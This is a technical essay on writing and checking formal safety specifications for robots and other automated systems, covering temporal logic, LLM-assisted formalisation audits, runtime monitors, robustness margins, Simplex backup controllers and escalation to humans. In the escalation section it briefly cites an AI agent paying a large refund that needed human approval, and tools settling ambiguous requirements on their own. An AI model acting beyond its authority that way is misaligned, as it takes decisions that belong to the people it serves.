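φ and not ψ

ψ and not φ

If neither search finds anything, the formulas mean the same. Otherwise the solver returns a concrete example. For the momentary-stop and stop-and-wait formulas, one search could return the creeping robot and the other the robot that drives on after the person steps away. The engineer then asks the warehouse staff, "Should the robot be allowed to do this?" They can answer without reading any logic.

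The evidence for this method is indirect. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Greenman and others in which people judged whether a single behaviour satisfied a formula. Those participants did better than those in the capture-the-flag experiment, but they had only two answers to choose from and already knew temporal logic, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of examples. They still found it harder to recognise behaviours that broke a formula than behaviours that satisfied it.

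The method can expose an error only if the second formula differs from the first on the point where the first is wrong. If both candidates require only a momentary stop, the solver will never produce the creeping robot as an example. Engineers can write alternatives themselves, for instance by moving an "always" or changing "less than" to "at most", or they can collect them from several people or models.

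### Translation back into English

Another check is to translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original requirement. How well this works depends on the wording. A careful reader has a fair chance of noticing the problem in "Whenever a person is near, the robot is stationary at some moment in the next two seconds", but "The robot stops within two seconds when a person is near" reads better and hides it. Even the first version may be unreliable, because the capture-the-flag participants were no more accurate with English than with symbols.

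A program can do this check without a person by translating the English into a second formula and having a solver compare it with the first. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, did this with 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. In all 64 cases, the second formula had the same meaning as the first. The same was true in 135 of 144 cases for a pump that delivers painkillers, and one round of repair fixed the other nine.

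A wrong formula can easily pass this test. If a model accurately translates the momentary-stop formula into English, and then accurately translates that English back into logic, it produces the same mistaken formula. The round trip tests whether the two translations undo each other, so even repeating it many times may not reveal an error made when the requirement was first translated into the formula.

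### The hemodialysis audit

Hall and Eiers also had one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, formalise each of the 64 requirements five times. A solver compared every pair of results for the same requirement. For 12 requirements (18.8 per cent), the model produced formulas with different meanings.

Several disagreements concerned boundaries. Two requirements set thresholds for detecting air in the blood, one for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the other for "200 to 400 mL/min". The text does not specify which threshold applies at exactly 200, and the five formalisations differed on this. The solver returned a flow of 200 mL/min as an example, and a designer can decide in seconds which threshold should apply there.

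In the experiment, the model itself was given the conflicting examples and rewrote each of the 12 requirements until five new formalisations agreed. All 12 reached agreement, which shows that the model interpreted the new wording consistently, but not that it chose the boundary the machine's designers wanted. The tool presents the rewritten requirement to a person for review, and only that person checks it against what the designers intended.

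The formalisations of the 52 requirements without disagreement may still be wrong. A model may interpret an ambiguous sentence the same way five times because that interpretation is the most common in its training data. The formal language can also hide differences in interpretation. Hall and Eiers used a logic that describes one state of the machine at a time, so "the blood pump stops and remains stopped" becomes a condition on the present state. That logic cannot distinguish stopping for a moment from staying stopped, so five formalisations would match even if the model had interpreted the phrase differently each time.

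The audit's check for redundant requirements also points to a possible misreading. One requirement is that the machine must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the line returning blood to the patient falls below a limit. Another is that the actual pressure must be "always at least 22.5 mmHg" from that limit. In the formal model this holds in every state, so the pressure can never reach the limit and the alarm can never be needed. Hall and Eiers report the alarm requirement as redundant and leave the final judgment to an engineer. But the second requirement may well mean that the limit should be set at least 22.5 mmHg below the normal pressure, in which case the alarm is still needed.

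### When independent versions share a mistake

Dai and colleagues give an example of a model repeatedly writing the same wrong specification. The task was to return the last position in a list at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. They had the model Qwen3.6-Flash write a specification 30 times. Five versions were correct, while eight made the same error of allowing the answer −1 even when such a position exists. This was the most common meaning, so a vote would choose the wrong formula, and a program that wrongly returned −1 would pass verification.

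Using several different models does not guarantee independence. Dai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the errors of different models also coincide, perhaps because they learned from similar text. Two engineers who learned from the same textbook may likewise both read "within 2 s" as "at some moment within 2 s".

Their remedy is to make the model express the requirement in two artificial languages that force it to build the formula differently. They call these contrapuntal languages, after the musical technique of combining independent melodies. The procedure has four steps:

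1. The model writes ten trial formulas in an ordinary logical language.
2. A program cuts the trial formulas into pieces and makes two sets of building blocks from them. Both sets can express every trial formula, but no formula has the same structure in both. In one language "if p then …" might be a single block with one gap to fill. In the other, "if … then …" has two gaps, and p is a block of its own.
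3. The model writes ten versions of the specification in each language.
4. A solver looks for a version in one language that is equivalent to a version in the other, and the procedure accepts only those.

Dai and colleagues compared this with voting and with the round trip through English on two collections of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. An accepted specification passed if, in tests, it allowed the outputs of correct programs and rejected those of every faulty one. The table gives the average share of accepted specifications that passed, for the weakest and strongest of the three model settings.

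| Method | GPT-5.4 mini, HumanEval+ | GPT-5.4 mini, LiveCodeBench | Qwen3.6-Flash with thinking, HumanEval+ | Qwen3.6-Flash with thinking, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check of meaning | 19.7% | 7.6% | 37.4% | 15.0% |
| Round trip through English | 21.6% | 9.2% | 59.5% | 30.7% |
| Voting | 23.8% | 11.0% | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| Contrapuntal languages | 47.5% | 38.1% | 76.2% | 62.5% |

The contrapuntal method did best in every column, but even its best result leaves almost a quarter of the accepted specifications wrong, which is far too many for a safety rule. It also found an acceptable specification for far fewer tasks than voting did: 29.8 against 73.3 per cent on HumanEval+, and 8.8 against 48.8 per cent on LiveCodeBench. The averages cover only tasks with an accepted specification, so part of the method's advantage may come from skipping harder tasks. The LiveCodeBench averages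 include only about 15 tasks per model setting.

Caution is still the right policy here, because when no specification is accepted, engineers at least know they have work to do. The trial formulas included a correct one for only 39.2 per cent of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13.0 per cent of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Voting accepted a formula for far more tasks than that, so many of the accepted formulas must have been wrong.

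Dai and colleagues also measured directly how often errors coincide. When two formulas in the ordinary language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way in 25.2 per cent of cases on HumanEval+. With one formula from each contrapuntal language, the figure fell only to 21.9 per cent. On LiveCodeBench it fell from 10.1 to 5.7 per cent. The two languages come from the same trial formulas, and the same model interprets the same English sentence for both, so a misinterpretation can produce the same error in both formulas.

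Disagreement also exposed a gap in one task's description. The task was to check whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another word, but the description didn't say what should happen if the word to look for is empty. The right result depends on what the program is for. In one contrapuntal language, all ten versions returned "yes" for this case, and in the other, eight out of ten returned "no". Among the ordinary formulas, 13 had returned "yes" and 2 "no", so a majority vote would have hidden the ambiguity.

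### Clarifying questions

Fang and colleagues' tool, ClarifySTL, asks clarifying questions before it writes the final formula. It looks first for missing information, such as a time limit or a threshold, and then for ambiguous phrases. To decide what to ask about an ambiguous phrase, it writes several candidate formulas, translates them back into English and compares the translations with the original sentence.

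Fang and colleagues report that the tool detects vague and ambiguous requirements with an average accuracy of 90.9 per cent, and that in an evaluation with people it clarified 93.8 per cent of the defective ones. These figures measure only how well the tool handles the English requirements. The formula can still fail to express the clarifications, as the paper's worked example shows.

The example begins with the requirement that during seconds 10 to 150, if a signal x₁ exceeds 0.2, another signal x₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The tool prompts the user for the size of the decrease, and the user replies 0.5. It then prompts for the start of the 30 seconds, and the user replies that they begin the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. Both prompts are sensible, but the translation loses the answer about timing. By the paper's definitions, the final formula means that if x₁ exceeds 0.2 at some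 moment between seconds 10 and 150, then x₂ is below 0.5 throughout seconds 0 to 30. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, the formula does not constrain x₂ from then on. It also requires a value below 0.5, whereas the clarified requirement was for a decrease.

Asking people to correct the formula itself can help. Andresel and colleagues reproduce results for nl2spec, an earlier tool that shows a person how it has translated each part of a sentence. On 36 difficult sentences, a user's corrections raised the share of correct formulas from 44.4 to 86.1 per cent with the model Codex, and from 33.3 to 58.3 per cent with GPT-3.5. Both models are long out of date, but the gain came from the user, who must know what the sentence should mean and recognise when part of it has been translated wrongly.

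### Proof of the translator

A restricted language such as FRETISH allows a stronger guarantee. It has a limited number of templates, so researchers can define mathematically what each one means and prove that the translator always produces a formula with that meaning. A language model offers no comparable guarantee, because it may translate the same sentence differently from one run to the next.

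The proof covers only the translation from the restricted sentence to the formula, and a person still has to choose the sentence. A proven translator would have correctly translated both of the meanings that the dressing robot's team gave to "timely". Or suppose a restricted language defines "within 2 seconds" as "at some moment in the next 2 seconds". An engineer who writes "whenever a person is near, the robot shall within 2 seconds be stopped" will get a formula that a momentary stop satisfies, along with a proof that the translation is correct.

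## Executability: whether a machine can run or monitor the specification

A formula can have the right meaning and still be of little use for a warehouse robot if no computer can run it or check it in time. Engineers want to run a specification before anyone writes the control software, to see what behaviour it allows. Once the robot is operating, they also want a program that detects when the robot violates the specification.

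### The dispute over executable specifications

Hayes and Jones (1989), in *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable*, warned against limiting a specification language to what a computer can execute. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, disagreed. He summarised their case in four arguments:

- A language that a computer can execute expresses less, because the author has to add the steps of a calculation to a description of the result.
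- Running a specification on a few cases is weaker evidence than proving a general property of it.
- Programmers may copy those steps when another design would be better, and the specification may return one result where several are acceptable.
- A program is easier to verify against an abstract specification than against one with its own algorithm and data structures.

A specification of sorting can leave out the method and state only that the output contains the same items as the input and that the items are in order. Fuchs wrote these two conditions almost unchanged in a logic programming language, where the programmer states conditions and the computer searches for values that meet them. The computer tries one ordering of the list after another until one meets both conditions. A list of ten items has about 3.6 million orderings, and a list of twenty has more than two billion billion.

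Fuchs accepted that such searches are slow, but he described ways to shorten them. He also accepted that an executable version is slightly less abstract. For example, to find a greatest common divisor, he had to add an upper limit so the search would end. He convincingly answered the objection about acceptable results with a sorting program that returned both permitted orderings when two items had the same key. He had no executable version of one example, a square root defined only by the existence of a real number with the right square. He argued instead that a specification should show how to find whatever it describes.

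Despite these drawbacks, an executable specification lets people try out a system before anyone builds it, when mistakes are still easy to correct. They can judge the system's behavior without reading formulas. Gravell and Henderson (1996), in *Executing formal specifications need not be harmful*, used execution this way to validate the published specification of a commercial software package. *Agile specifications* (2009) suggested that, after twenty years of progress, a computer might be able to run programs containing statements in first-order logic, which Hayes and Jones had thought infeasible.

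The two sides agreed that a few test runs cannot show how a system behaves in general. Suppose an engineer runs the momentary-stop formula, which allows the warehouse robot to stop and then creep towards a person. If the program returns only one permitted behaviour, it may be one in which the robot stops and waits, and the engineer will approve the formula.

Hayes and Jones's point about copying also applies to safety rules. Rule 1 allows any braking pattern that stops the robot within 2 s. An executable version must specify one, such as waiting 0.5 s and then braking at 1 m/s². Programmers who treated that pattern as the requirement would reject a robot that braked sooner. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the abstract rule as the requirement and using the executable version only for trials.

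AI coding tools have revived the argument. Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) disputes claims that such tools can generate code from specification documents alone. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* distinguishes a specification, which corresponds to a set of possible programs, from code, which is one member of that set. This distinction fits Hayes and Jones's position. A tool that turns a specification into code therefore selects one program from that set, and somebody has to check the selection.

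### Simulating, deriving and monitoring

"Executable" can refer to three different abilities:

| Ability | What the program starts from | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The rules and a sequence of events | A behaviour that the rules allow |
| Derivation | The rules and the environment assumptions | A controller that obeys the rules whenever the assumptions hold |
| Monitoring | The rules and a record of the running robot | A verdict on its behaviour so far |

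A specification may support one of these uses but not another. No program can derive a controller from the robot's original two rules, because they are unrealizable, but a monitor can still check each rule. The rule that the robot must eventually leave the aisle is easy to obey, but no monitor can detect a violation of it.

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) describes deriving software from a formal specification as a way to reduce programming faults, and cites work that generates controllers and movement plans from formal designs. Any faults in the specification remain, and the controller will reproduce them.

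Engineers also write robot missions in notations that a robot can run directly. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026) compares four of these and finds no widely accepted standard. One of the four is the behaviour tree, in which a signal travels down from the root at regular intervals and each branch it reaches returns "success", "failure" or "running". A "fallback" node tries its branches in order until one succeeds or is still running. For the warehouse robot, a fallback node could check that the aisle ahead is clear and run the action "stop" if it is not.

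Such a tree specifies what the robot does, but does not have to state what must never happen. If an engineer forgets the branch that handles people, the tree will still run and every action in it may return "success". To detect the omission, engineers need a separate rule about people and a way to check the robot's behaviour against it.

### What a monitor can conclude

A monitor has only the record of what has happened so far, while a temporal-logic formula may concern an unlimited future. It can return three verdicts:

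- "Satisfied": the formula will hold however the run continues.
- "Violated": the formula will fail however the run continues.
- "Not yet known": some continuations satisfy the formula and others do not.

Which verdicts are possible depends on the formula. Here are five rules about the robot's battery and charger:

| Rule | Can a monitor ever report "satisfied"? | Can it ever report "violated"? |
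|---|---|---|
| The battery always has some charge | No | Yes |
| The robot eventually reaches the charger | Yes | No |
| The robot reaches the charger within 8 hours | Yes | Yes |
| The robot always returns to the charger eventually | No | No |
| The robot is never away from the charger for more than 8 hours | No | Yes |

The fourth rule requires the robot to keep returning forever. A monitor's verdict on this rule stays at "not yet known", however much computing power is available, because a robot that has been away for a long time may still return, and one that has returned many times may stop. The fifth rule adds a time limit, so a monitor can detect a violation.

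Rule 1 is the same kind of rule as the first and fifth. A monitor can detect a violation, but it can never report that the rule has been satisfied while the robot is in service, because another person may always come near. A shift without an alarm shows only that the monitor detected no violation during that shift.

### Measuring the margin

Signal temporal logic, the logic for measured quantities introduced with the gearbox example, also has a numerical version that gives each formula a value called its robustness. The value is positive if the behaviour satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size is the margin. Robustness can therefore distinguish a robot that stops a metre from a person from one that stops a centimetre away, which a yes-or-no verdict does not.

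Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *Video2STL*, who use robustness to train robots on tasks shown in videos, set out the standard definitions. Write ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at time t, and x(t) for the measurements at that time. Then:

ρ(f(x) ≥ 0, t) = f(x(t))

ρ(always φ, t) = the lowest value of ρ(φ, t′) over the times t′ that the formula covers

ρ(eventually φ, t) = the highest value of ρ(φ, t′) over those times

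"Always" takes the value at the worst moment, and "eventually" takes the value at the best. (Strictly, these are the infimum and the supremum, which also exist for signals that approach a value without reaching it.)

Take the robot on a dry floor, with a person standing still 2 m ahead when the sensors detect them:

| Seconds after detection | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
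| Speed (m/s) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distance to the person (m) | 2.0 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Suppose the distance must stay at least 0.1 m for these two seconds, so that distance − 0.1 ≥ 0 throughout. The lowest value of distance − 0.1 is 0.125 − 0.1 = 0.025, so the robot satisfies the rule with 2.5 cm to spare.

Now suppose that the robot counts as stopped below 0.05 m/s and must stop at some moment within 2 s. The condition is "0.05 − speed ≥ 0", and the robustness is the highest value of 0.05 − speed during those 2 s. That value is 0.05 m/s, reached at the two-second mark, when the speed is zero. On a wet floor, if the person is beside the robot's path so that nothing interrupts the braking, the robot is still moving at 0.75 m/s after 2 s, and the robustness is 0.05 − 0.75 = −0.70 m/s.

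The logic combines two conditions with "and" by taking the smaller of their values. For the dry floor that would mean comparing 0.025 m with 0.05 m/s, so engineers have to put the quantities on a common scale first. The overall value then depends partly on the scale they chose.

Robustness can also mislead when researchers alter it to suit a learning program. The lowest and highest values each depend on a single moment, so researchers often replace them with smoother functions that use several moments. Atasever and colleagues warn that such a function can make a violation look like a success. One common substitute for the highest value adds the exponentials of all the values and takes the logarithm of the sum. If a condition fails by 0.1 at each of two moments, the true highest value is −0.1, but this function returns about +0.59. Atasever and colleagues use a smoothing function that always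 keeps the correct sign.

### The robot's late verdict

The robot is on the wet floor again, this time with the person standing 2 m ahead, and a monitor checks whether it stops within 2 s. The robot hits the person after 1.5 s, still moving at 1 m/s. At that moment the monitor's verdict is "not yet known", because the robot still has half a second to stop. The monitor can report a violation only when the 2 s have passed, half a second after the collision.

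A monitor can give an earlier warning by checking whether the robot is still able to meet the deadline. At t seconds after detection, the robot has 2 − t seconds left, and braking at rate a from speed v takes v/a seconds. Once the reaction time is over, the monitor should therefore warn if:

v > a × (2 − t)

If the engineers expect a dry floor, they set a to 1 m/s². On the wet floor, the robot's speed after 0.6 s is 1.45 m/s, above the 1.4 m/s limit, so the warning comes 0.9 s before the collision. That is enough time to sound a horn but not to stop, because the robot is 1.1 m from the person and needs 2.1 m to stop.

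To prevent the collision by braking, the monitor has to warn before anyone comes near. It can check at every moment whether the robot could stop in time if a person appeared now:

0.5 + v/a ≤ 2

Here a must be the braking rate that the current floor allows, perhaps estimated from the robot's last few stops. On a dry floor, a speed of 1.5 m/s just meets the condition. On a wet floor, where a is 0.5 m/s², the robot would need 3.5 s to stop from that speed, so the monitor warns until the robot has slowed to 0.75 m/s. In effect, the monitor now checks an environment assumption. However, the robot slows down on every damp patch, even where nobody appears, and it still needs a rule for what to do after a warning.

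Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, notes that late detection can lead to unsafe behaviour. He discusses predictive monitors, which use a model of the system to reach a verdict from a shorter record. Their verdicts depend on the model's accuracy, so a monitor that assumed a dry floor would detect problems late on a wet one. Ferrando also proposes that language models could suggest how a run is likely to continue, with the monitor discarding suggestions it cannot verify. The paper offers no experiment to support this, and he acknowledges that a language model may respond too slowly for driving or surgery.

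### What the sensors report

The formula for Rule 1 refers to the actual distance between the robot and a person, but the monitor receives an estimate from a perception system. Luckcuck points out that sensor readings may be noisy and that AI methods for recognising objects are often statistical. The monitor can therefore give an incorrect result even if the formula is correct.

Suppose the distance estimate can be wrong by 0.3 m in either direction. A person 1.9 m away may appear to be at 2.2 m, so the monitor does not start its two-second count. Engineers can make the monitor treat anyone at an estimated 2.3 m or less as near. This error will then never cause it to miss someone within 2 m, but it may raise alarms about people as far away as 2.6 m.

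Robustness measures how much error a verdict can tolerate. Taking the lowest or highest of several values never enlarges an error, so if every measured distance is within 0.3 m of the truth, the robustness of a rule about distance is too. A calculated robustness above 0.3 m proves that the true behaviour satisfied the rule, and one below −0.3 m proves that it did not. The robot's margin of 0.025 m on the dry floor is far too small to confirm with this sensor.

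Delay adds to the error. A reading that is 0.2 s old is out by 0.3 m if the robot is driving at 1.5 m/s, and by more if the person is walking towards it.

An allowance for error does not help if the perception system misses the person altogether. The monitor then has no record of anyone nearby and reports no violation. If the robot's controller uses the same perception system, the controller and the monitor will fail together. Giving the monitor a separate sensor, such as a contact strip on the bumper or a camera on the warehouse ceiling, makes this less likely, although a contact strip responds only after the robot has touched someone.

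### From FRET requirements to monitors

FRET, the NASA tool that the dressing robot's team used to find conflicts, can export its formulas as contracts in the CoCoSpec language or as monitors in Copilot, a NASA language. The Kind 2 model checker verifies a model of the system against the contracts. Engineers generate C code from the monitors, and this code runs alongside the system.

*Adventures in FRET and Specification* reviews four projects that took requirements further in this way. Its counts show how many requirements used the timing "eventually" or no timing at all:

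| System | Requirements in FRET | "Eventually" or no timing | What the team did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engine controller | 42 | 14 | Tried to attach contracts to a model of the controller |
| Lung ventilator | 121 | 22 | Built a model by hand in Event-B, a notation for proofs |
| Inspection rover | 28 | 13 | Generated contracts for Kind 2 and built an Event-B model by hand |
| Robotic arm for grasping space debris | 20 | 17 | Wrote Dafny specifications and runtime monitors by hand |

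Generating contracts automatically worked for the rover, with some manual help. FRET cannot express "for every" or "there is", so the team used placeholder variables for these phrases in seven requirements and filled them in after the translation. For the engine, the team used a naming convention to cover all the sensors. The engine's model came directly from an industrial partner and was so large that the team had difficulty attaching contracts to it.

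Mode changes were also awkward to specify. Engineers can easily write in FRET that a rule applies in a given mode, but FRET has no built-in way to require a switch to another mode, so they have to track the mode with their own variable. Some of the ventilator's requirements could not be written in FRET at all. Kind 2 could not verify some of the rover's properties, so the team used Event-B for the planner that has to find an obstacle-free path. Event-B has no built-in treatment of time, so the team had to assume a clock for the ventilator.

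The review describes only the arm's monitors in detail. The team built them by hand from the FRET requirements and the Dafny specifications, rather than through the Copilot route. The monitors read the messages passing between the robot's components and used formulas about the past, which have a definite answer at every moment. For example, a monitor can always check whether the arm has ever been in the same position as its target, but it can't always tell whether the arm ever will be. Running the monitors in simulation and on a physical test bed exposed mistakes in the requirements, which supports Fuchs's argument that running a specification is a way to validate it.

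In the table, 66 of the 211 requirements use "eventually" and so set no deadline for a monitor to check, a problem the review does not discuss. FRET's formula uses "eventually" if an engineer chooses the word or leaves out the timing. One of the engine's requirements is that if sensors are faulty while the controller is tracking the pilot's commands, the controller shall satisfy its control objectives. It has no timing, so a controller that had failed to meet its objectives for an hour would not yet have violated the formula. A monitor could report the failure only if engineers added a deadline or treated the end of the flight as one.

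### AI-written drone missions

A mission in ordinary English is not executable, but a language model can turn it into a program that is. Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026), in *AeroEval*, tested how often such programs do what the mission asks. Their system checks a program for a drone in stages:

1. A parser checks the syntax.
2. A second check looks for commands that the drone's software does not provide, or that come in the wrong order.
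3. A language model compares the program with the mission and looks for missing phases, such as the return to the depot.
4. The program flies a simulated drone.
5. A last check compares the recorded flight with the mission.

A program that fails at any stage goes back to the language model that wrote it, with a description of the fault, and the new version starts again at the first stage.

The researchers used 20 navigation tasks with known correct paths and five types of more complex mission: delivery, surveying a farm, inspecting a cable, inspecting a radio tower, and searching for a target and following it. They ran each complex type ten times. In the main experiments, o3-mini both wrote and judged the programs. The researchers also repeated the complex missions with Gemini-3.1-Pro.

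For the complex missions, o3-mini wrote 293 programs, of which 151 passed the first three stages. Of the programs that passed, 103 (68 per cent) then failed in the simulator or in the check of the recorded flight, all of them in the delivery, farm and radio-tower missions. The other 48 passed every stage, although the paper also gives the number of accepted programs as 44, the number of runs that ended in success.

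These programs looked correct when read, but in a separate experiment without the flight check, delivery programs sent the drone straight into a building in eight of ten runs, and all ten farm surveys started from the wrong edge of the field. A reader of the code would have had to work out the drone's path and compare it with a map to notice either fault.

With up to 15 attempts at each mission, the full system reached an accepted program in 44 of 50 runs. A single attempt without the checks succeeded in 17. Part of the gain comes from the extra attempts. For the complex missions, "accepted" also means that the system's own checks passed the program, and the last check, made by a language model, is unreliable. Experts labelled 15 recorded flights, 12 of them bad, and the model passed three of the bad ones. The sample is small, but a checker that misses about a quarter of bad flights could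 inflate the success rate.

The navigation tasks give firmer evidence, because a program measured how far the drone's path was from the correct one, with a tolerance of 2 m at each waypoint. An earlier system that already used simulator feedback completed 11 of the 20 tasks, and adding the staged checks raised this to 19.

For the complex missions, the language model used a list of coordinates and a written description of the surroundings to judge whether the drone had kept clear of obstacles, without any geometric calculation. An ordinary monitor could measure that clearance and report its robustness in metres. The language model would then need to judge only the parts of the mission that nobody had managed to express as a formula.

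## Safe escalation: handing over when the specification does not settle the case

A monitor can report that the warehouse robot is about to break a rule, but someone or something still has to act on the report. Escalation means passing a decision to a backup controller, a person or a higher authority when the specification does not settle it. The need can arise before deployment, when engineers find a gap in the specification and have to decide how to handle it. It can also arise in operation, when the robot meets conditions that its specification does not cover and may have only seconds to hand over control.

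Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check is enough because the necessary information arrives at different times. In their example, a caregiver tells a service robot to visit three rooms and bring water if needed. A check made before the robot sets off can reject a plan that enters a room during rest hours, but it cannot detect a clinical procedure that closes Room 15 just before the robot arrives.

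At either stage, a handover is safe only if three separate claims are true:

| Claim | Before deployment | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger comes in time | Somebody finds the gap before release | The monitor acts while the backup can still keep the robot safe |
| The receiver can act | The person asked has the authority and knowledge to decide | The backup controller works from this position, or an operator has the view, controls and time to help |
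| The interim state is safe | The robot stays out of the affected aisles until there is a ruling | The robot waits somewhere that is safe to wait |

Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others. For example, a monitor may detect every wet patch immediately but send the alert to an operator who is no longer on duty.

### Gaps found before deployment

Suppose the engineers discover that Rules 1 and 2 conflict when someone is standing beside the robot during a fire alarm. They have three options. They can return the specification to the people who wrote it, which is enough if the conflict comes from a wording mistake. They can ask the people responsible for fire safety to decide which rule comes first. Or they can pass the specification on with a restriction, for example that the robot may work only in aisles closed to staff.

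A restriction turns the gap in the specification into an assumption about the environment. Somebody has to keep staff out of those aisles, and the robot still needs a safe response if a person walks in. Whether the restricted use is acceptable depends on the evidence for the whole deployment.

Some gaps in a specification need a ruling because the answer is not written down anywhere. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, give the example of "Prioritize VIP traffic", an instruction that a company's networking and billing teams may read differently. They also describe a strict speed target that conflicts with a rule to encrypt every request, where nobody has said which comes first. An engineer or a coding tool that picks an answer in either case has made a decision that belongs to someone else.

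One proposal is to ask when the specification has rival readings, such as the conflicting formulas in the hemodialysis audit. The engineers can take the disputed case to the person responsible.

People also discover some requirements late. Krentsel and colleagues note that a company may realise only after an AI agent has paid a large refund that such refunds need human approval. Engineers therefore cannot settle every case before release, however many questions they ask.

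### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture hands over control during operation, using a decision module to switch between a complex controller that normally drives the system and a simpler safety controller that stands by. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Engineers have to verify the safety controller and the decision module, but the complex controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. This general approach is called runtime assurance, and ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for using it in aircraft.

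*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state recoverable if the safety controller, taking over at that point, will keep the system within its safety limits from then on. A robot driving at 1.5 m/s one metre from a person has not hit anyone, so it is still within the limits. But it needs 1.875 m to stop, so its state is not recoverable.

The decision module checks the robot at intervals, so it has to allow for what could happen before the next check. Write s for the current state, Δ for the time between checks, R for the set of recoverable states, and Reach(s, Δ) for every state the system could enter during that time under the complex controller. The complex controller may keep control only if:

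Reach(s, Δ) ⊆ R

In words, every state the system could reach before the next check must be recoverable.

Suppose the robot's safety controller only brakes, and the decision module checks the distance to the nearest person every 0.2 s. At 2.1 m the state is recoverable. But if the complex controller keeps driving, the robot will be 1.8 m from the person at the next check, which is 7.5 cm too close. The module must therefore switch at any distance below 1.875 + 0.3 = 2.175 m.

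*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common technique of shrinking the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long a step lasts. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, uses a wider margin, switching when the system could leave its safe region in less than two intervals.

The robot's switching distance depends heavily on the assumptions:

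| Assumptions, with the robot at 1.5 m/s | Needed by the safety controller | Lost before the next check | Switch below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, person still, check every 0.2 s | 1.875 m | 0.3 m | 2.175 m |
| Dry floor, person still, check every 1 s | 1.875 m | 1.5 m | 3.375 m |
| Wet floor, person still, check every 0.2 s | 3.0 m | 0.3 m | 3.3 m |
| Dry floor, person approaching at 1 m/s, check every 0.2 s | 3.875 m | 0.5 m | 4.375 m |

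A robot that switches early may hardly move in a busy aisle. If it allows for people walking towards it, it will brake for anyone within about 4.4 m. Staff might then push it aside or switch the monitor off. To reduce the braking, the engineers could lower the robot's top speed, check more often, or measure which way people are walking instead of assuming that everyone is walking towards it.

Working out what the system could reach involves a similar trade-off for the decision module. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), conditions that engineers calculate in advance take little computation to check but can be unnecessarily cautious. Other designs do the calculation while the system is running, which takes computing time. One such design falls back on a stored safe plan if the calculation does not finish.

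The decision module also needs a rule for switching back. If the robot resumed driving as soon as the person was 2.18 m away, it might brake again a moment later and alternate between the two controllers. To prevent this, *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the backup to stay in control for a minimum time, so that the system settles before the complex controller returns.

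The argument relies on the decision module having accurate information about where people are. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour simple, well-understood guards around AI components, but point out that a guard for a self-driving car may also need AI to perceive other vehicles.

### Stopping before asking

A person usually takes much longer to respond than a backup controller. Suppose a robot driving at 1.5 m/s detects an object 5 m ahead that it cannot identify, and asks an operator who takes 8 s to answer. If the robot keeps driving at that speed, it will hit the object after 3.3 s, before the operator answers.

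If the robot brakes first, it stops after 2.0 s and 1.875 m. It then waits 6 s for the answer at a standstill, about 3.1 m from the object. Asking a person is safe only if:

time to answer + time to carry out the answer < time until harm

Stopping helps because it usually lengthens the time until harm. In automated driving, a minimal risk condition is the stable condition that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. It is often a stop, but where the vehicle stops matters. Bloomfield and Rushby give a failed train that halts as an example of a safe failure. The halt is safe because railway signals keep other trains away.

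Now suppose the robot's aisle crosses a forklift lane, and a traffic light holds the forklifts back for 5 s each time the robot crosses. The lane is 3 m wide and the robot is 1 m long, so the robot needs about 2.7 s to get clear. If it stops halfway to ask the operator, it will still be in the lane when the forklifts get a green light, so it should leave the lane before asking.

A robot that crosses a traffic lane needs more specific rules than "stop if in doubt". It must not enter the lane unless there is room to stop on the other side. If its motor fails halfway across, it cannot leave, so something else has to keep the lane safe, for example by holding the light red until the lane is empty.

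Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, had made similar distinctions. After a partial loss of its main driving functions, a Cruise car was supposed to slow down while steering out of high-risk areas such as intersections. After a total loss, it was supposed to stop quickly in its lane. The company also had different responses for different kinds of collision, and in October 2023 one of its cars carried out the wrong response.

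### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and included a redacted copy of the firm's report in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

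The woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 s before it reached her. The car started to brake 0.25 s before contact and was still moving at 18.6 mph when it hit her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the collision only by braking from the moment she landed, and concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

The car stopped 1.78 s after contact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car's response to a collision depended on the other road users involved, the point of impact and the apparent severity. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Here, a frontal collision should have led to an emergency stop.

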